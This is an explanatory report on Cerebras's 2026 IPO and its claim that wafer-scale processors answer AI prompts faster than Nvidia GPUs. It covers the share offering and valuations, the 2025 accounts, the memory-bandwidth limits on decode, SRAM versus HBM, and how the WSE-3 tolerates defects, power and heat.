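# Cerebras's wafer-scale inference pitch at its 2026 IPO and its challenge to Nvidia

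## What did Cerebras sell to investors in May 2026?

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and builds computers and data-centre services around them. Each processor takes up a whole silicon wafer, whereas other chipmakers cut a wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras raised $5.55 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 14 May 2026. The buyers got about 14 percent of the shares and less than 1 percent of the votes. They were also betting that people will want AI models to answer much faster than most do now, and that a wafer-sized processor is the best way to achieve that speed.

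### Inference and the chips it runs on

Training a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a separate job from using it. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called weights, by running huge amounts of text through it. Inference is using the finished model to answer a prompt. The answer is made of tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. The model produces them one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. Inference speed is usually measured in tokens per second.

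Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that do many small calculations in parallel. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that run AI. Like nearly all chips, a GPU is made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The factory prints many copies of the same circuit, called dies, on the wafer and normally cuts them apart. Nvidia's B200, which Cerebras chose for its comparisons, joins two dies in one package. Cerebras leaves the dies on the wafer and wires them together into a single processor.

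By 2026 inference had become a very large market. In its final prospectus, the legal document describing the company to potential shareholders, Cerebras attributes the growth to three quantities that multiply: how many people use AI, how often they use it, and how much computing each use takes. For the first two it cites surveys, including one in which the Pew Research Center found that about 62 percent of US adults interacted with AI at least several times a week by June 2025. It also cites Google, which reported in October 2025 that its Gemini models were handling 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or nearly 500 million a second.

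A single request can now take many times as much computing as a simple chatbot reply did, because the models themselves have changed. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Agents carry out a chain of steps, such as editing a program, running it and fixing what broke, with more inference at each step.

### From founding to flotation

Andrew Feldman, Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker founded Cerebras, and Feldman is its chief executive. The five engineers had worked together at SeaMicro, a server company that the chipmaker AMD bought in 2012. Accounts differ on whether Cerebras was founded in 2015 or 2016. The founders say they made their first bets in 2015, and they incorporated the company in April 2016.

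Cerebras announced its first Wafer-Scale Engine in 2019, a second in 2021 and the current WSE-3 in March 2024, each made with a finer manufacturing process than the last (16, 7 and 5 nanometres, by industry labels). For years, only a handful of supercomputing centres and life-science companies bought systems. The founders wrote in their letter to investors that "the market wasn't ready", and revenue in 2022 was only $24.6 million. ChatGPT, released late that year, changed the demand for all kinds of AI computing. In August 2024, Cerebras opened an inference service, which let customers pay for fast answers over the internet without buying the hardware.

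Cerebras filed for an IPO the next month. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) reports that the listing stalled amid scrutiny of the company's ties to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that supplied 85 percent of Cerebras's 2024 revenue. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025, after raising $1.1 billion from private investors in September at about $36 a share. GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* gives the valuation in that round as $8.1 billion. In January 2026 Cerebras raised another $1 billion at about $89 a share.

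### The offering

Cerebras launched its second attempt at an IPO on 4 May, offering 28 million shares at an expected price of $115 to $125 (Cerebras, 2026). A week later it raised the range to $150–160 and the number of shares to 30 million, and on 13 May it set the price above that range, at $185 (Renaissance Capital, *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems prices upsized IPO at $185*, 2026). The sale raised $5.55 billion. Cerebras sold only new shares, so the money went to the company and not to earlier investors. About $5.41 billion remained after the banks' fees and other costs.

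Trading opened the next day at $350, 89 percent above the offer price, Shetti, Wang and Cherney reported for Reuters. The shares briefly rose to more than double the offer price. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) reports that they closed at $311.07, up 68 percent. Buyers in the offering gained, but the company had sold the shares for about $3.8 billion less than they were worth at the closing price.

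Investors bought Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Class B stock, held by the founders, employees and pre-IPO investors, carries 20 votes per share. Class N stock, which customers can acquire through warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), carries no votes. The three classes otherwise have the same economic rights. Cerebras estimated that Class B holders would have about 99.2 percent of the votes after the offering, enough to elect every director and to block or approve any takeover.

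#### Why the valuations differ

Press reports over two days valued Cerebras at anywhere from $56 billion to $107 billion. The figures differ because the share price moved and because the reports used different share counts. The prospectus lists 215.1 million shares outstanding after the offering. A "fully diluted" count also includes unissued shares that employees could receive through options and stock awards, and customers through warrants. Shetti and colleagues' fully diluted value of $106.75 billion at the opening price implies about 305 million shares.

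| Share price | On 215.1 million shares outstanding | On about 305 million shares, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $185 (offer) | $39.8 billion | $56.4 billion |
| $350 (first trade) | $75.3 billion | $106.8 billion |
| $311.07 (first close) | $66.9 billion | $94.9 billion |

So SiliconANGLE's $67 billion and GamesBeat's $95 billion are based on the same closing price but different share counts. The lower figure somewhat understates what the company was worth because it leaves out about 28 million employee options, with an average exercise price of $4.97, that their holders will almost certainly exercise. The higher figure somewhat overstates it by including a warrant for 33.4 million shares that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns in full only if it buys far more computing than it has committed to.

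Counting only shares outstanding, Cerebras's valuation rose by about half, from $26.6 billion to $39.8 billion. The Next Web's *Cerebras raises $5.55bn in the biggest US tech IPO since Snowflake* reports a larger rise, from $26.6 billion to $56.4 billion in five weeks, because it mixes two share counts. The $26.6 billion is what the shares outstanding would have been worth at $125, the top of the first price range, while the $56.4 billion is a fully diluted figure.

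#### Which record it set

The headlines also differ on which earlier IPO to compare with Cerebras's. The Next Web's comparison with Snowflake, a data company that raised $3.8 billion in 2020, is the least useful because a "largest since" record should name the last larger offering, and Snowflake's was smaller. GamesBeat, citing CNBC, names Uber, which raised about $8 billion in 2019. Nolan and Goldman add Rivian, an electric vehicle maker that raised $12 billion in 2021. Cerebras's IPO was the largest by a US technology company since Rivian's if a carmaker counts as a technology company, or since Uber's if it doesn't.

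It was also the largest IPO of 2026 up to that day, and remained the largest for four weeks. On 11 June the rocket company SpaceX raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026). S&P Global (2026) puts the figure at $86.2 billion, which is roughly the total including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. In November the AI company Anthropic raised $81 billion. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) calls this the all-time record, which is correct if SpaceX raised $75 billion but not if it raised $86.2 billion. Cerebras's offering was less than a tenth the size of either company's.

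### The argument to investors

In their letter at the front of the prospectus, Cerebras's founders argue that AI is "a communication-bound problem," in which processors spend their time waiting for data from memory or other processors and faster arithmetic does little to help. They contrast this with graphics, which depends on doing many things in parallel, and mobile computing, which depends on saving power. They estimate that communication within a chip is thousands of times faster than communication between chips, so they argue for keeping as much of the traffic as possible on one chip by making it as large as a wafer allows.

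Cerebras backs this by comparing its WSE-3 with Nvidia's B200. The WSE-3 has 46,225 square millimetres of silicon, 4 trillion transistors and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The company puts its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read that memory, at 2,625 times that of a B200. The often-repeated "58 times larger" compares the wafer with a single B200 die, but the transistor and memory comparisons use the whole two-die package. The wafer is about 29 times larger than that package. The company's main selling point is answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU-based systems give, though it notes in a footnote to the launch announcement that the advantage varies with the model, the workload and the date.

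The second half of Cerebras's argument is about who needs a fast chip. Suppose a reasoning model generates 20,000 tokens of working before it answers. The user waits more than three minutes at 100 tokens per second, but about 13 seconds at 1,500. If an agent takes ten such steps in a row, the wait at the slower speed grows to about half an hour. Cerebras concludes from this kind of arithmetic that users will drop slow tools, and that a faster system can fit more reasoning into the time users are willing to wait and so return a better answer.

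Cerebras's leading example is programming. A developer who has to wait on an AI tool loses focus, and coding products had gone from almost no revenue in 2023 to billions of dollars a year by 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code alone reportedly had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion by February 2026. The other two examples are research assistants and voice applications. Voice is perhaps the clearest case, since a pause of even a second or two makes a spoken conversation awkward. The coding revenue shows that people will pay for AI that writes code, but those products grew mostly while running at ordinary GPU speeds, so it doesn't show how much more anyone would pay to get the same code sooner.

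The prospectus also cites how broadband changed what people did with the internet, and Google's finding that small delays in search results made people search less. The founders ask readers how much they would have to be paid to give up broadband again. This is only an analogy, and it doesn't fit an agent working overnight, because no one is waiting for its results the way a person waits for a search.

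For the size of the market Cerebras turns to forecasts from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company.

| Market | 2025 | 2029 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training infrastructure | $185 billion | $380 billion | 20% |
| AI inference that Cerebras could address | $66 billion | $292 billion | 45% |
| Both together | $251 billion | $672 billion | 28% |

Inference grows more than twice as fast as training in these numbers and adds more dollars over the four years ($226 billion against $195 billion), but training is still the larger market in 2029. The inference figure includes document-sorting jobs that can run overnight as well as voice assistants that have to reply at once, so only some of that spending will go to whoever is fastest.

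Feldman responded to doubts about demand by saying it already exceeded supply. He told Nolan and Goldman that OpenAI and Anthropic "have vastly more demand for their offering than they have compute to make it." A general shortage of computing helps any company with working chips to sell, including Cerebras. But this is a different reason to buy the shares from the one in the founders' letter, because it would also apply to a slower chip.

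### The 2025 accounts

Cerebras reported revenue of $510.0 million for 2025, up 76 percent from $290.3 million in 2024, and net income of $237.8 million. But its operations lost $145.9 million, more than the $101.4 million they lost the year before.

| 2025 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 510.0 |
| Cost of revenue | −310.9 |
| Operating expenses, mostly research and development | −344.9 |
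| **Operating loss** | **−145.9** |
| Gain on the forward contract | +363.3 |
| Interest, dividends and other income | +27.4 |
| Income tax | −7.1 |
| **Net income** | **237.8** |

*Rows may not add exactly because of rounding.*

Under the forward contract, which dated from an earlier funding round, Cerebras had promised to issue preferred shares to certain investors at a fixed price, and the investors had promised to buy them. As the company's estimated value rose, accounting rules required Cerebras to record a growing liability for its promise to sell at the old price, and it booked a $401.3 million loss on the contract in 2024. In April 2025, the investors' commitment expired with shares still unbought. This ended Cerebras's obligation, and it booked the remaining $363.3 million liability as a gain.

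The 2025 gain brought in no cash and mostly reversed the 2024 loss, and neither is a good measure of how the business was doing. Without the gain, Cerebras would have had a net loss of about $125.5 million in 2025. The company's own adjusted figure is a loss of $75.7 million, which is smaller because it also excludes the cost of paying employees in stock.

Many reports gave the 2025 profit as $87.9 million, which is the figure in the accounts for net income attributable to common shareholders. Before the IPO, holders of preferred stock owned much of Cerebras and had a right to share in any dividends. In such cases, the rules for calculating earnings per share divide the year's profit between preferred and common shareholders as if the company had paid it all out. The preferred holders' part of the $237.8 million was $150.0 million, which left $87.9 million, or $1.64 per common share. The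 smaller figure therefore depends on the same one-off gain as the full profit. The preferred stock converted into Class B shares at the IPO, which removed the reason for the split.

The new shareholders were buying into a hardware company that was turning itself into a cloud provider. Hardware still brought in 70 percent of revenue in 2025, but a cloud provider has to build machines and rent data centres before it earns anything from them. Cerebras spent $382.7 million on property and equipment that year, mainly systems for its cloud, up from $23.4 million in 2024. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, fell from 42.3 to 39.0 percent. This was mostly because the margin on cloud and other services fell from about 61 percent to 30 percent, while the margin on hardware improved. Cerebras warned investors to expect a "significantly lower" overall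 margin in the near term, as it rushed to open more capacity.

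## Why does memory speed limit how fast a model answers?

Cerebras's founders told investors that AI processors spend their time waiting for data. This is true while a model generates its answer, but mostly untrue while it processes the prompt. The two stages use a processor so differently that some operators now run them on different machines.

### Prefill and decode

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta that hardware researchers often use as a test case, has 80 layers and 70 billion weights. To process one token, the processor multiplies the numbers that represent the token by each layer's weights in turn. This takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition.

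In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. The processor fetches each layer's weights from memory once and applies them to every token. For a 1,000-token prompt, it does about 2,000 operations for each weight it fetches, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching.

The second stage, decode, produces the answer. The model can't start on a token until it has chosen the previous one, so for a single user the processor applies the weights to only one token at a time. It fetches all 70 billion weights, does two operations with each, and then fetches them again for the next token, because a GPU's on-chip memory is far too small to hold them.

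In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), a study from Nvidia's research arm, Davies, Crago and colleagues modelled a chip based on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The chip can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but decode needs only two operations per byte if each weight takes up one byte. They calculate that with few users the main arithmetic units do 1 percent or less of the work they are capable of. *SPAD* (2025) supports this with a simulated H100, an earlier Nvidia GPU, which ran decode only 22 percent slower with half its cores.

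The processor also has to fetch the KV cache. Each layer has an attention step, which compares the new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid recalculating those, the system stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. Prefill builds this cache, and decode reads all of it for each new token and adds one more entry. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size in bytes for one user:

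2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has eight key-value heads (parallel parts of the attention step) in each layer, with 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, every token adds about a third of a megabyte to the cache. The cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes (GB) for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of 128,000, which is nearly a third the size of the weights.

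Once prefill has built the cache, an operator can send it to another machine for decode. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the two stages often run on different servers. These servers can use different chips. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business will do prefill on its own Trainium chips and decode on the WSE-3. The cache has to cross a network before the second machine can continue the answer, but each machine does the work that suits it. According to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026), a watt used for memory bandwidth during decode produces more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

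### The bandwidth bound

A processor can't finish a token before it has read everything the token needs. This gives a simple upper limit on decode speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. The table divides the bandwidth of four systems by that size, leaving out the KV cache. Bandwidth is in terabytes (TB) per second.

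| System | Memory bandwidth | Upper bound for one user |
|---|---|---|
| One B200 | 8 TB/s | 57 tokens per second |
| Eight B200s | 64 TB/s | 457 |
| Rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs | 576 TB/s | 4,114 |
| WSE-3 | 21,000 TB/s | 150,000 |

A full 128,000-token cache raises the reading to 183 GB per token and lowers every bound by about a quarter.

The model doesn't fit in the WSE-3's 44 GB of memory. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) report in *Cerebras*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Cerebras spreads the model over four wafers, each holding some of the layers. A token passes through the wafers one after another, so only one wafer at a time reads its layers for that token, and the bound stays at 150,000.

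No Cerebras system comes close to that speed. The company claims a speed advantage of up to 15 times over GPUs, but the bounds for single processors differ by a factor of 2,625. Once reading from memory takes only a few millionths of a second, other delays dominate, so the bound is a poor predictor of a wafer's speed even though it explains well why a GPU is slow.

On a GPU, the speed limit set by memory is far below the one set by arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates both for a 7-billion-weight model on an A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. Memory bandwidth allows about 145 tokens per second for one user, while the arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000. Operators use some of the idle arithmetic capacity by batching requests from several users.

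Storing the weights in fewer bits also raises the bound. At four bits, the 70-billion-weight model shrinks to 35 GB and one B200 could reach 229 tokens per second. This can reduce accuracy somewhat, though Tirumala and Wong (2024) reported in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* that a 340-billion-weight Nvidia model scored 81.1 on a general knowledge test at both 16 and four bits. According to Xie and colleagues, most commercial inference is moving to four bits. For a model of that size, many GPUs therefore now have to read much less than the 140 GB per word in Cerebras's prospectus.

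#### Splitting a model over several GPUs

A model has to generate tokens one after another, but several GPUs can share the work of generating each token. In tensor parallelism, an operator cuts every layer into slices and gives each GPU one slice. The GPUs read their slices at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. Cerebras therefore overstates the limit when it argues in the prospectus that the work "cannot be parallelized" because each token depends on the previous one. The table's figures for eight and 72 GPUs are for the ideal case, in which the bandwidths add up fully.

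He, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *WaferLLM* that adding GPUs does not shorten the response time for a single query. That is true if each GPU stores whole layers, since each token has to pass through the GPUs in turn, but adding GPUs can shorten the response time if each one stores a slice of every layer.

But slicing also adds delay, because each GPU ends up with only part of a layer's result, and the GPUs have to exchange and add up their parts before the next step can begin. *SiFAR* (2026) counts two such exchanges per layer, or 160 per token for Llama 3 70B. Davies and colleagues allow for three per layer and assume that each takes 1.5 microseconds in a large group of chips. Over 80 layers, this adds up to 0.36 milliseconds per token, enough to cap the speed at about 2,800 tokens per second even if reading memory took no time.

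In their results for Llama 3 70B with a short context, eight modelled chips, each with half the bandwidth of a B200, reach 486 tokens per second, 32 reach about 1,200 and 128 reach about 2,100. Sixteen times as many chips therefore give a little over four times the speed. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) likewise calculates a best number of H100s for each model, and warns that real systems will be slower than its theoretical maximum.

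This supports the founders' argument about communication between chips better than it supports their comparison of memory speeds. A GPU operator can get much more memory bandwidth by adding GPUs, but each exchange between them adds a delay that faster memory can't remove.

#### Models that use only part of their weights

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Patel and Singh note that Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At 16 bits, the processor reads about 26 GB per token instead of 93 GB, so the upper limit on speed for one B200 rises from 86 to 310 tokens per second.

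The WSE-3's bound rises by the same factor, so its relative advantage in bandwidth doesn't change. But the next token may need any of the experts, so all 93 GB must stay in memory. That fits in one B200 but would take three WSE-3 wafers. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need less bandwidth for their size but just as much capacity, which suits HBM better than SRAM. GPUs lose part of the benefit when the experts sit on different chips, because some chips then have more to read than others.

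### SRAM and HBM

SRAM, the memory on the WSE-3, usually stores each bit in a circuit of six transistors. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit, so it fits many more bits into the same area. HBM consists of stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. All its data enters through connections along the processor's edge, which has room for a limited number of them.

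SRAM has no such bottleneck. Cerebras puts 48 kilobytes of it next to each core, and all of the WSE-3's 900,000 cores can read their own memory at once. The 21 petabytes per second that the company quotes probably includes both reads and writes. Each core can read 16 bytes and write eight per clock cycle, so 900,000 cores running at a billion cycles per second would move 21.6 petabytes per second. If the quoted figure does include both, the wafer can read its weights at about 14 petabytes per second, and the bound above falls to roughly 100,000 tokens per second, which is still more than a thousand times what HBM allows.

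SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Xie and colleagues report that memory occupies about half of the WSE-3's area, which works out at roughly 525 square millimetres per gigabyte. The largest die that a factory can normally print is 858 square millimetres, so even a die that was half SRAM would hold less than 1 GB. Most chips therefore carry a few hundred megabytes at most and use it as a cache, a temporary store for data that the processor is working on. Groq, a chip designer that keeps whole models in SRAM, fits 500 megabytes on each chip, so it would need 280 chips to hold the 140 GB model.

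SRAM also uses less energy than HBM. Ma and Patterson's rough numbers for a current HBM stack, 40 watts at 1,638 gigabytes per second, work out to about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte. The WSE-3 draws 25 kilowatts in total. Even if all of that went into moving data to and from memory at the full 21 petabytes per second, it would be only 1.2 picojoules per byte, a twentieth as much. Patel and Singh put a DRAM access at hundreds of times the energy of an on-chip one, but their figures are for an older generation of chips and ordinary DRAM, which uses much more energy than HBM.

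SRAM is falling further behind HBM in capacity. The first Cerebras wafer had 18 GB of SRAM, the second had 40 GB and the WSE-3 has 44 GB. Xie and colleagues explain that SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking as manufacturing improves, so adding memory to a wafer now means fewer or smaller cores. The largest HBM stack grew from 24 GB in 2022 to 64 GB in 2026, though Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35 percent between 2023 and 2025.

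Ma and Patterson judge designs that rely on SRAM alone "insufficient" because language models soon outgrew them. They work at Google, whose own AI chips use HBM, but the capacity figures support their judgment. Those figures are a weaker argument against using SRAM for decode, where a buyer may accept needing several wafers in return for speed.

### What the prospectus's multiples compare

Cerebras's comparisons with the B200 are arithmetically correct and use figures confirmed by Nvidia's own documents, but they don't all compare the same things.

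| Cerebras's claim for the WSE-3 | Its figure | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 58 times larger | 46,225 mm² | One B200 die, about 800 mm² |
| 19 times more transistors | 4 trillion | Both dies, 208 billion |
| 250 times more on-chip memory | 44 GB of SRAM | SRAM on both dies, about 0.18 GB |
| 2,625 times more memory bandwidth | 21,000 TB/s from SRAM | HBM of the package, 8 TB/s |

The size comparison is the least useful, because customers cannot buy a single B200 die. Nvidia says all its Blackwell products have two dies, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes per second. Tirumala and Wong give the pair's total area as more than 1,600 square millimetres.

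Cerebras's memory multiple is a fair comparison of SRAM. Nvidia's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists a 126-megabyte cache plus 256 kilobytes in each cluster of cores. A B200 has 148 clusters, so the total is about 165 megabytes, close to what the multiple implies. But a GPU keeps a model's weights in HBM, and the eight B200s in Nvidia's DGX server have 1,440 GB of it, or 180 GB each. A B200 therefore has four times as much memory for holding a model as a WSE-3.

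The bandwidth multiple compares SRAM with HBM, which is reasonable for decode because that is where each processor keeps its weights. Nvidia's specifications for the eight-GPU server and, in *DGX GB200*, for the 72-GPU rack both work out to 8 terabytes per second per GPU. But one wafer is a much bigger purchase than one GPU. Xie and colleagues think it more useful to compare a wafer with about 16 GPUs, or roughly $1 million of hardware. Sixteen B200s in Nvidia's servers also draw a similar amount of power, up to 28.6 kilowatts compared with the wafer's 25. The WSE-3 has 164 times their combined bandwidth of 128 terabytes per second.

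Both companies have since brought out faster hardware. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, which on Ma and Patterson's figures can supply about 16 terabytes per second, twice as much as a B200. Cerebras's CS-4 runs the WSE-3 design at double the clock speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*. Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* gives 129.6 petabytes per second for the three wafers in each CS-4, or 43.2 per wafer. One wafer still has about 2,600 times the memory bandwidth of one GPU, and each wafer still holds 44 GB.

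## How can a whole wafer work as one chip?

Engineers have wanted to use whole wafers since at least the 1970s, but they kept cutting them up because of how factories print circuits and because every wafer has defects.

### Why factories cut wafers up

A lithography machine prints a circuit by projecting light through a patterned mask, called a reticle. It can expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres before it moves along and prints the next copy, which limits a die to 858 square millimetres. Cerebras says the largest known chip before its own was about 840 square millimetres. The factory leaves narrow strips between the copies for the saw, and no wires cross them.

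Defects are the other obstacle. A flaw in the silicon or an error in printing can ruin any circuit it touches, so a larger chip is more likely to fail. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If defects land at random and a single one is fatal:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) uses a rate of 0.001 defects per square millimetre, reportedly the figure for the 5-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes its wafers. The formula then gives these yields:

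| Chip | Area | Expected defects | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chip | 100 mm² | 0.1 | 90% |
| Medium chip | 400 mm² | 0.4 | 67% |
| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | 0.8 | 44% |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 46,225 mm² | 46 | Less than 1 in 100 billion billion |

Several companies tried to build wafer-scale chips anyway. Texas Instruments and ITT worked on them in the 1970s and 1980s but never released a product. The best-funded attempt was Trilogy Systems, co-founded in 1980 by the mainframe designer Gene Amdahl, which raised more than $200 million. Its planned chip was 64 millimetres on a side, with less than a tenth of the WSE-3's area. Floods delayed Trilogy's factory and later ruined its clean room, and Amdahl concluded that the idea needed a yield of 99.99 percent, which he thought was a century away. A paper by He et al. attributes the failure to low yields and weak demand. Anamartic,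 a British company, developed a memory product from whole wafers in 1989, but it couldn't get enough wafers and closed in 1992.

### Wiring the dies together

Cerebras starts with a wafer of separate dies, like any other chip designer. Lal counts 84 of them in *Cerebras WSE-3*, in a grid of 12 by 7, each about 17 by 30 millimetres and well within the exposure limit. During manufacturing, TSMC adds wires across the strips where a saw would normally cut the dies apart. Cerebras developed this step and keeps the details secret, but says it fits into TSMC's existing process. The finished chip is a square 215 millimetres on a side, about the largest that fits on a standard round wafer.

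Wiring dies together on one wafer saves a lot of energy. He et al. estimate that sending one bit from die to die takes about 0.1 picojoules on a wafer, compared with tens of picojoules between chips on a circuit board.

### Small cores and spares

Memory makers have long built spare cells into their chips to replace faulty ones, and WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* describes Cerebras as copying this approach. Makers of large processors do something similar with cores, the units that do calculations. Nvidia builds 144 into each H100 but sells it with 132 switched on, so it can still sell a die with a few bad cores at full price.

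How well this works depends on how much silicon each defect disables. An H100 core is about 6 square millimetres and a WSE-3 core about 0.05. Cerebras estimates that the 46 defects on its wafer disable 2.2 square millimetres in total, while the 59 defects on a wafer of H100-sized dies disable 361.

The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active, and spare links between the cores. According to *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, a SIGOPS article by the *WaferLLM* researchers, the driver software reconfigures the links to bypass faulty areas, so programmers see a complete rectangular grid. The 70,000 inactive cores are about 1,500 times the expected number of defects. Cerebras probably needs so many because defects can cluster and a spare is only useful if it is near the core it replaces.

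Small cores make a chip the size of the WSE-3 possible. Cerebras's "100x" is correct for the area that one defect disables, but it doesn't mean that the company gets more working silicon from a wafer. About 93 percent of the WSE-3's cores are active, compared with 92 percent of the H100's. Cutting a square out of a round wafer also wastes more of it. The WSE-3 uses 46,225 of about 70,700 square millimetres, while 72 H100-sized dies use 58,608.

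The 93 percent figure is also not the share of wafers that Cerebras can sell. The company claimed a 100 percent yield for the WSE-2 in 2021, but in its 2025 account it acknowledged that a cluster of defects could disable a whole chip and that even fault-tolerant chips "will not yield close to 100%". Cerebras loses an entire wafer to a failure of that kind, while Nvidia loses one die out of 72.

### Power, heat and expansion

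Processors run at around one volt, so delivering most of the WSE-3's 25 kilowatts takes a current of about 20,000 amperes. If that current came in from the edges, too much power would be lost as heat in the wiring before it reached the middle. When Cerebras presented its first wafer in 2019, it described sending the current straight through the circuit board behind the wafer, so that power enters across the wafer's whole surface. A water-cooled metal plate on the other face carries the heat away.

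The wafer draws less power for its size than a B200, at about 0.5 watts per square millimetre compared with about 1.1, if both figures include the rest of the server. But its heat is hard to remove evenly because the surface is so large. Cerebras's founders write that nobody knew how to do this without the coolant warming up before it reached the far side.

Heat also makes a circuit board expand more than silicon. Silicon grows by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius and a typical board by about 15 millionths. If both warm up by 50 degrees, the board grows about 0.02 millimetres more than a die 30 millimetres wide, which ordinary solder joints can tolerate. Across the full wafer the difference is 0.13 millimetres, enough to break the connections or crack the silicon. Cerebras designed a flexible connector that sits between the wafer and the board and absorbs the difference.

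The founders write of this period, "We failed for a long time." Cerebras reportedly spent about $200 million before it had a working system in July 2019. It delivered its first systems in 2020.

### Inside the WSE-3

Finer manufacturing has let Cerebras fit more onto the same area of silicon. Its first wafer had 1.2 trillion transistors and 400,000 cores, and the WSE-3 has 4 trillion transistors and 900,000 cores.

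Each core consists of an arithmetic unit, 48 kilobytes of SRAM and a router. The cores share no memory, so when one needs data that another holds, the routers pass it along a mesh, a grid in which each core connects only to its immediate neighbours. SIGOPS explains that a mesh needs little wiring and makes power and cooling simpler, whereas the wiring needed to connect every core directly to every other would grow far faster than the number of cores.

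In a mesh, a message takes longer the farther it travels. With 900,000 cores, the grid is about 950 cores wide, so a message from one corner to the opposite one makes about 1,900 hops. At one hop per clock cycle and about a billion cycles per second, this takes nearly two microseconds. Davies and colleagues allowed only 1.5 microseconds for an exchange between GPUs in a large group. The founders' claim that communication is thousands of times faster on a chip than between chips is therefore plausible for neighbouring cores, but in terms of delay it isn't true for opposite corners of the wafer.

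Cerebras (2026) launched the CS-4 in August 2026 with faster-clocked wafers called "WSE-3 Turbo". SemiAnalysis reports that these wafers also draw twice the power, so they give off about as much heat per square millimetre as a B200.

ServeTheHome lists peak speeds of 125 petaflops (million billion arithmetic operations per second) for the WSE-3 and 750 petaflops for the three Turbo wafers together. These figures are for sparse arithmetic, in which the cores skip multiplications by zero. Most language models use dense arithmetic, for which He and colleagues put a wafer's speed in the tens of petaflops.

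### What the mesh demands of software

WaferLLM, a system built by He and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, runs language models on Cerebras's previous-generation wafer, the WSE-2, which has 850,000 cores and 40 GB of SRAM. They describe wafer-scale hardware by four properties, abbreviated PLMR.

| Property | On the wafer | What software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelism (P) | Hundreds of thousands of cores | Divide each operation into very many pieces |
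| Latency (L) | The farthest memory is about 1,000 times slower to reach than a core's own | Send data to nearby cores where possible |
| Memory (M) | 48 kilobytes per core | Cut weights and KV cache into small chunks |
| Routing (R) | A WSE-2 router can address at most 32 destinations | Use a few fixed paths |

Software that ignores these properties wastes the hardware. In an early version of the paper, He and colleagues adapted two existing systems to the WSE-2 and used them to run Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-weight model. Ladder, which treats all memory as shared, as on a GPU, generated 15 tokens per second. T10, written for a chip whose cores can all reach each other equally quickly, generated 418. WaferLLM generated 2,700 on the same wafer.

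#### Multiplying matrices on a mesh

Most of the work in decode is multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector, the list of numbers that represents the current token. WaferLLM gives each core one tile of the matrix and the matching piece of the vector. Each core computes only part of a sum, so the cores in a line have to add their results together. If each core adds its number and passes the total on, a line of 600 cores needs about 600 steps. WaferLLM's method, MeshGEMV, splits the line into groups that add their numbers at the same time, then adds the group totals. With about 25 groups of 25 cores, this takes roughly 50 steps. SIGOPS reports that MeshGEMV is 2.5 to 3 times faster than the methods used on GPU clusters.

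Prefill processes many tokens together, so it multiplies one matrix by another. The cores repeatedly multiply the tiles they hold and then pass them on in a ring. If a straight row of cores passed tiles in order, the last core would have to send its tile all the way back to the first while the others waited. MeshGEMM avoids this by changing the order. In a row of five, core 1 sends to core 3, then 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2, and 2 back to 1. No tile travels more than two hops at a time, however long the row is. In their paper, He and colleagues show that no ring in a straight row can get the longest trip below two hops.

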